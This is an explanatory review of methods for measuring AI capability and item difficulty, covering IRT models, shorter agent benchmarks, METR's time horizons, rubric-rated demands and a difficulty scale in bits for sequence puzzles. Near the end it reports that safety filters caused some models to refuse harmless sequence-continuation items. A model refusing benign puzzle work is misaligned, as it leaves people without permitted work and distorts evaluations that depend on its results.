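A language model's size (its number of parameters) also predicts its scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two ways of combining size with benchmark results. Observational scaling laws summarise scores by principal components and use these to predict other scores. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model uses latent factors that depend partly on size and allows for measurement error in the scores.

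He had results from 4,395 language models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. He left out each task in turn, estimated five abilities from the other 18, and used the weakest 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the strongest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the strongest 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap between their averages comes from one task, on the timing of events. Both predict much better than size alone, so results on other tasks contain information that size doesn't. Kearns didn't test a version with one ability, so the experiment can't show whether five abilities predict better than one.

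He also argues that the general factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, while in the structured model, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a version without size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%) once he had converted the scores to a logistic scale, so the dominant factor seems to have broken up because of the conversion rather than because the model included size. Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

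### Shorter tests for AI agents

Short tests are especially attractive for agents that use tools, because one attempt at a task can take many steps. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on several benchmarks, the median cost of one run on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified was $163.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used an idea from IRT without fitting an IRT model. It kept only tasks with a pass rate P between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts, since P(1 − P) is large in that range. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. On the six with cost data, it would cut the median cost of testing one agent from about $720 to $280.

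The table shows the average rank correlation with the full benchmark, along with the worst result from random samples of the same size:

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Mid-range tasks | Random tasks, average | Random tasks, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
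| CoreBench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

These correlations are higher than they would be on new tasks, because the full score includes the selected tasks. Even if every result were chance, the score on a random 39 of the 89 tasks would correlate at about 0.66 with the full score. Krumdick and colleagues avoided this problem by never using the same items for testing and scoring. Tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail also do little to separate agents' full scores, so mid-range tasks already largely determine the original ranking.

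The rule suits average agents better than the strongest ones. If an agent's ability is two logits above the level that gives a 50% chance of passing a task, its result on that task provides less than half the maximum information about its ability. An adaptive test would give that agent harder tasks. The rule also needs enough mid-range tasks, and SciCode, a set of 65 scientific programming tasks, had only four.

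### Where averages and random samples are enough

Better item selection matters less as a test gets longer. On Terminal-Bench, random samples of tasks did as well on average as mid-range tasks, and even the worst sample did well. Random selection also caught up on most of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks as the tests got longer.

Regression can also beat IRT when there are many answers. It overtook the multidimensional model of Krumdick and colleagues at 1,024 items when each method's items were all selected in advance. Regression has an advantage in this comparison because it fits a new formula for every target benchmark, while IRT uses one set of abilities for all of them. But someone who wants to predict a single benchmark has no reason to give up that advantage.

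Simple averages also don't depend on item parameters that may be wrong or out of date, and they are enough to rank agents that have answered the same questions.

### Predicting a new kind of agent

A method that predicts well for language models like those in its training data may predict poorly for different ones. A scaffold, the software that manages an agent's tools, memory and retries, can change which tasks are easy. When Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, the best selection method for each benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.95 and explained 90% of the variation in scores. When he left out all the agents with a particular scaffold, the rank correlation was still 0.92, but the explained variation fell to 65%. On Online Mind2Web, the score predictions became less accurate than simply predicting the average score for every agent. A short test may therefore rank a new kind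 of agent correctly but predict its score poorly.

Krumdick and colleagues predict that a new model will fail any item that every training model failed. This is sensible for similar language models, but it guarantees errors for a much stronger agent that can solve those items. Their main data also leave out reasoning models and consist mostly of short tasks with clear answers. They tried one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks and saw no significant loss of accuracy. That is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about agents that work for hours with tools.

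The most relevant test for predicting future agents is to fit the model to older agents and predict newer ones. Ndzomga did this by adding agents in order of submission. With the best method for each benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.90 and the predictions explained 71% of the variation in scores. However, the test on Terminal-Bench covered only three and a half months. Ndzomga also warns that a large jump in capability can make the selected tasks uninformative and require running the full benchmark again.

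## Can difficulty be defined without relying on which agents were tested?

Difficulty can be defined without relying on which agents were tested if the measure comes from outside the response matrix. Researchers have used the time a skilled person needs for a task, ratings of what the task demands, and the length of the shortest description of its solution. Each of these measures replaces the pool of agents with another reference, such as a group of people or a single language model. Only agents' results can show whether the measure matches what is hard for AI systems.

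### How the pool of agents affects difficulty

Under the Rasch model, the gap in difficulty between two items doesn't depend on which agents attempt them, but this holds only if the data follow the model. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding tasks and visual puzzles, and three quarters of the agents are like A, which passes 80% of the coding tasks and 20% of the puzzles. The rest are like B, which does the reverse. The pool as a whole passes 65% of the coding tasks and 35% of the puzzles, so a Rasch fit estimates that the puzzles are 1.24 logits harder. If three quarters of the agents are like B instead, it estimates that the coding tasks are 1.24 logits harder, even though the items are the same.

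When every agent fails an item, its estimated difficulty depends mostly on the prior. A benchmark designer also can't use a response matrix to determine how hard a new task will be for next year's agents.

### The choice of unit

The second limit applies even when the Rasch model is exactly right. Replace each ability and difficulty by its exponential, $\xi = e^{\theta}$ and $\delta = e^{b}$, and the formula becomes

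$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{\xi}{\xi + \delta}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry form, and it predicts the same chance of a pass in every cell. But the distances between agents change:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in logits (θ) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Exponential scale (ξ) | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

In logits, agent 3 is as far ahead of agent 2 as agent 2 is of agent 1, but on the exponential scale the second gap is 2.7 times the first. If the three agents were released a year apart, progress was steady in logits and accelerating on the exponential scale, and no set of passes and failures would be evidence for one description over the other.

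### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this problem affects every graph of AI progress. Claims that AI is accelerating or slowing down need a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. He thinks existing measures can usually show which of two AI systems is better, but not by how much.

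He first questions the curve that converts scores into distances. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. A straight line would make the first step about 1.5 times as large as the second. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their scores as well as the logistic curve did (R² of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the curve). Data can sometimes show which curve is better. Chess organisations switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores are too noisy near 0% and 100% for a similar test.

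Models like Myszkowski's avoid the choice of curve, but they give only an order.

Lewis also points out that benchmarks change along with the AI systems. In the index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the average discrimination of earlier ones. Many of them test reasoning, and they appeared around the same time as reasoning models, so part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from the tests. He calls this far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may also look less discriminating because most recent agents score near their ceilings.

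If the Rasch model holds, a logit does have a meaning, because one more logit of ability multiplies an agent's odds of passing any given item by about 2.7. On the exponential scale, doubling the agent's ability ξ doubles those odds. This is enough for someone who wants to know how often an agent will succeed at tasks like those in the benchmark.

Lewis accepts this, but he denies that the odds of answering questions correctly measure skill. If one student gets six questions right out of ten and another gets four, the first has 2.25 times the odds of success, but nobody would conclude that the first is 2.25 times as good at maths. In another of his examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. The gap in logits between Alice and Bob is large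 for the first employer and small for the second, although the difference in productivity is the same.

This objection seems right for claims about the speed of progress, but it matters much less for choosing an agent or predicting its results. The reply also applies only to the Rasch model, because the factor differs from item to item in a 2PL model.

### METR's time horizon

METR takes its unit from human working time. It times skilled people on each task and then fits a logistic curve to each agent's passes and failures:

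$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here t is the time people need for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is close to a 2PL model with ability log h and difficulty log t, except that the difficulty comes from people's times and the slope α belongs to the agent instead of the item.

With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the odds of success are h/t, where h is the agent's horizon and t is the task's length. An agent with a one-hour horizon then passes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

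Adding or removing other agents doesn't change an agent's horizon, and a task that every agent fails still has a difficulty. But the formula still has only one dimension. If a coding task and a visual puzzle both take people an hour, it predicts that an agent is equally likely to succeed at either, so it can't describe agents A and B. Because each agent has its own slope, two agents' curves can cross, with one better at short tasks and the other at long ones. In practice the slopes are similar enough that Lewis doubts whether fitting them separately is worth the trouble.

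*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added a figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. However, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR therefore needs longer tasks to measure stronger agents, and people must first spend days completing those tasks.

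The choice of units also matters for the horizon. Measured in minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (426 minutes) was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Lewis prefers the logarithmic scale because the time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. Adults recall multiplication tables in seconds but might need weeks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. On this view, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals represents steady progress.

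Human time also depends on which humans METR tests. Its own engineers were about ten times faster than the outside testers on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If every tester were twice as slow, all the horizons would double and the trend would stay the same. Using faster people for some tasks than for others is a bigger problem, because it changes how the tasks rank by difficulty.

A mismatch between human time and difficulty can distort the fit. Oddly, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about 25%. Lewis suggests that the short tasks, which are single steps of software work, separate agents less sharply than the long ones do. The fit uses one slope for both groups, so changing the short-task failures to passes makes the whole curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

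### Rating what each item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) define difficulty on many dimensions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who built PSN-IRT.) They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating one kind of demand an item makes, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess.

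GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items and fitted a curve for each model and each demand. For natural science, for example, they took the items at each level of scientific knowledge, left out any item rated higher on another demand, and plotted the share the model passed. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

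Llama's ability of 4.3 depends much less on the mix of items than its average score does. Llama passed 62% of the natural science items. If the test contained 500 copies of every level 5 item, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its pass rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability. Testing a hundred more language models would not change its ability either.

However, the method doesn't fully separate the abilities. If an item is at level 4 in both natural science and logical reasoning, a model that fails it because of poor reasoning gets a lower score for scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also assume a success rate of zero at level 20. To keep the curves well behaved, they add this as an artificial point and give it half of the total weight. If a model still passes most items at level 5, its 50% point depends heavily on that addition.

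For prediction, they used the ratings in another way. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to forecast each language model's result on an item from the item's 19 ratings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 for guessing. These are averages over the 15 language models:

| Forecast based on | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks |
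|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned Llama model reading the item | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Average word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 |

On whole benchmarks left out of training, the method based on rated demands still reached 0.75, while the other two methods dropped much further. It takes four seconds to train per language model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned method. JE-IRT did worse than guessing on some new benchmarks.

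But the result doesn't show that AI systems have 18 separate abilities. Six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as all 18, and the forest doesn't use the ability estimates. Part of the AUC may also come from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones rather than ranking the items within each benchmark.

These figures come from the March 2025 version, in which the strongest language model tested was OpenAI's o1. *Nature* published the study in 2026. Agents have improved a great deal since March 2025, which will test the claim that the scales don't saturate. The existing test already had too few top-level items to challenge o1.

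### Predicting difficulty from item features

Explanatory IRT keeps the response matrix and asks what makes the items in it hard. The classic version, the linear logistic test model, replaces each item's difficulty with a weighted sum of its features:

$$b_j = w_0 + w_1 x_{j1} + \dots + w_m x_{jm}$$

Suppose the fitted model starts at a difficulty of −1 logits, adds 0.5 for every file an agent has to edit, and adds 1 if the task requires a browser. A new task that requires editing three files and using a browser then has a predicted difficulty of 1.5 logits, before any agent has attempted it. A more flexible version adds an error term for each task, since no list of features is complete.

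*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) tested how well this approach works for tasks that agents perform with tools. Krsteski and Meyer collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas including software engineering, web navigation and cybersecurity. They used a Rasch model to estimate each task's difficulty and standardised the estimates within each benchmark. They then tried to predict these estimates from information available before any agent attempts the task.

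One group of features measures a language model's uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about a task, and smaller language models read this text. At each point, the researchers recorded how widely a small model spread its probabilities over the possible next words. Other features included the length of the task description and a numerical summary of the reasoning text (an embedding). The table shows rank correlations between predicted and fitted difficulties:

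| Features | Benchmarks seen in training | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| All features | 0.40 | 0.23 |

These predictions are weak. A correlation of 0.40 could help a designer sort candidate tasks for an existing benchmark, but 0.23 is of little use for judging a single task in a new one. Errors in the fitted difficulties also lower the correlations, so the features may predict difficulty slightly better than these correlations indicate. However, the method uses only about a twenty-fifth of the tokens that ten attempts at each task would need.

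Krsteski and Meyer also show why AUC can make such predictions look much better than they are. When passes and failures come from many agents, a forecast can separate them using only the agents' abilities:

| Difficulties used in the forecast | AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the results | 0.94 |
| The average of each task's benchmark | 0.81 |
| The same for every task | 0.72 |

A forecast that treats all tasks as equally hard therefore scores 0.72. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating AUC separately for each language model, but the middle row shows how much a forecast can gain from benchmark averages alone.

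Explanatory IRT still depends on which agents were tested. The difficulties that Krsteski and Meyer predict come from their 497 agents, and a different set of agents would have produced different difficulties and weights. The prediction errors can still reveal problems with a task. A task that turns out much harder than predicted may have a broken grader or be impossible to complete, and one that turns out much easier may have appeared in the agents' training data.

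### Difficulty in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) goes furthest in removing agents from the definition of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the general scales, bases his new test on the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. Each item is a sequence to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. These are the first letters of the chemical symbols in periodic table order, so the next term is M, for magnesium.

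The difficulty of an item depends on how hard it would be to find the rule by systematic search. It is a version of a quantity called Levin's Kt:

$$Kt = \min_p \big[-\log_2 P(p \mid \text{sequence}) + \log_2 \tau(p)\big]$$

Here p is a rule or hint that lets a reference language model continue the sequence correctly. P is the probability the model assigns to the wording of p after reading the first terms, and τ is the number of tokens it generates when it applies p. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 contributes 10 bits. If the model then generates 4,096 tokens to work out the continuation, that adds 12 bits, for a total of 22. Each further bit doubles the work of a search that tries likely hints first.

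A sequence also needs a single defensible answer. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c if the nth letter appears n times, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice. The test includes such an item only if additional terms make every rival rule clearly more complicated than the intended one.

Other language models generated and checked the items. Of 151 candidates, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the reference. Twelve other language models then attempted them. Items with more bits were clearly harder, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between an item's difficulty in bits and its average success rate. With two other reference models, fewer items passed, and the correlations were −0.72 and −0.53.

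A simpler measure, the number of characters in the shortest rule that the search found, may explain much of this result. Its correlation with success under Qwen3-14B was −0.70. Bits had a clearer advantage on the harder half of the items with the six strongest language models (a correlation of −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule), but that comparison uses only about 25 items.

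The scale's main advantage is that it extends beyond what current AI systems can do. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve, falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item has 380. A weak reference model can certify such an item because it is given the rule and only has to apply it, while the agent has to find the rule. However, only 10 items are above 190 bits, and safety filters affected some of them. Without a fallback model to answer in their place, Anthropic's models refused at least once on 8 of the 10.

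The unit still depends on the choice of reference model. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because the smaller model needs more bits for the same items. Hernández-Orallo finds that the two sets of abilities are nearly proportional, so an agent with twice another's ability on one scale has about twice its ability on the other. If this holds more widely, the zero of the scale would not depend on the reference model, and only the unit would be a matter of convention. The evidence so far comes from twelve language models and three reference models, two of which belong to the same family.

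Even a perfect scale in bits wouldn't fully answer Lewis. Equal steps would represent equal multiples of search effort, but an agent need not find rules by that kind of search, and continuing sequences is only one kind of task.

### What each definition assumes

| Source of difficulty | What replaces the pool of agents | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | The people who did the tasks | Tasks that take people longer are harder for agents |
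| Rated demands | The rubrics and the model that applies them | The rubrics cover what causes agents to fail |
| Item features in explanatory IRT | Nothing, since the weights come from the pool | The weights also hold for new agents and tasks |
| Description length in bits | One reference language model | A rule that is costly to find for the reference model is costly for other agents |

The time people need to complete a task is the easiest measure of difficulty to understand and the most directly linked to practical use. But visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI are much harder for many language models than you would expect from how long they take people. Completion time also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of skill that tasks require.

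Rated demands can make that distinction, and they have the best evidence of predicting results on new tasks. They are probably the best starting point for comparing agents with uneven skills. The definition in bits is better suited to testing agents stronger than any person, because researchers can measure an item's difficulty without anyone having to solve it first. So far, they have applied this definition only to sequences.

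An analyst can check all of these assumptions with a response matrix. If human time were a complete measure of difficulty, an agent's pass rate would differ only by chance among tasks that take people equally long. Larger differences show that something else makes some of those tasks hard. An analyst can also predict each item's difficulty from human time or rated demands, then correct the prediction using agents' results. The estimate for a new task then starts from information outside the agent pool and relies more on agents' results as more of them attempt the task.
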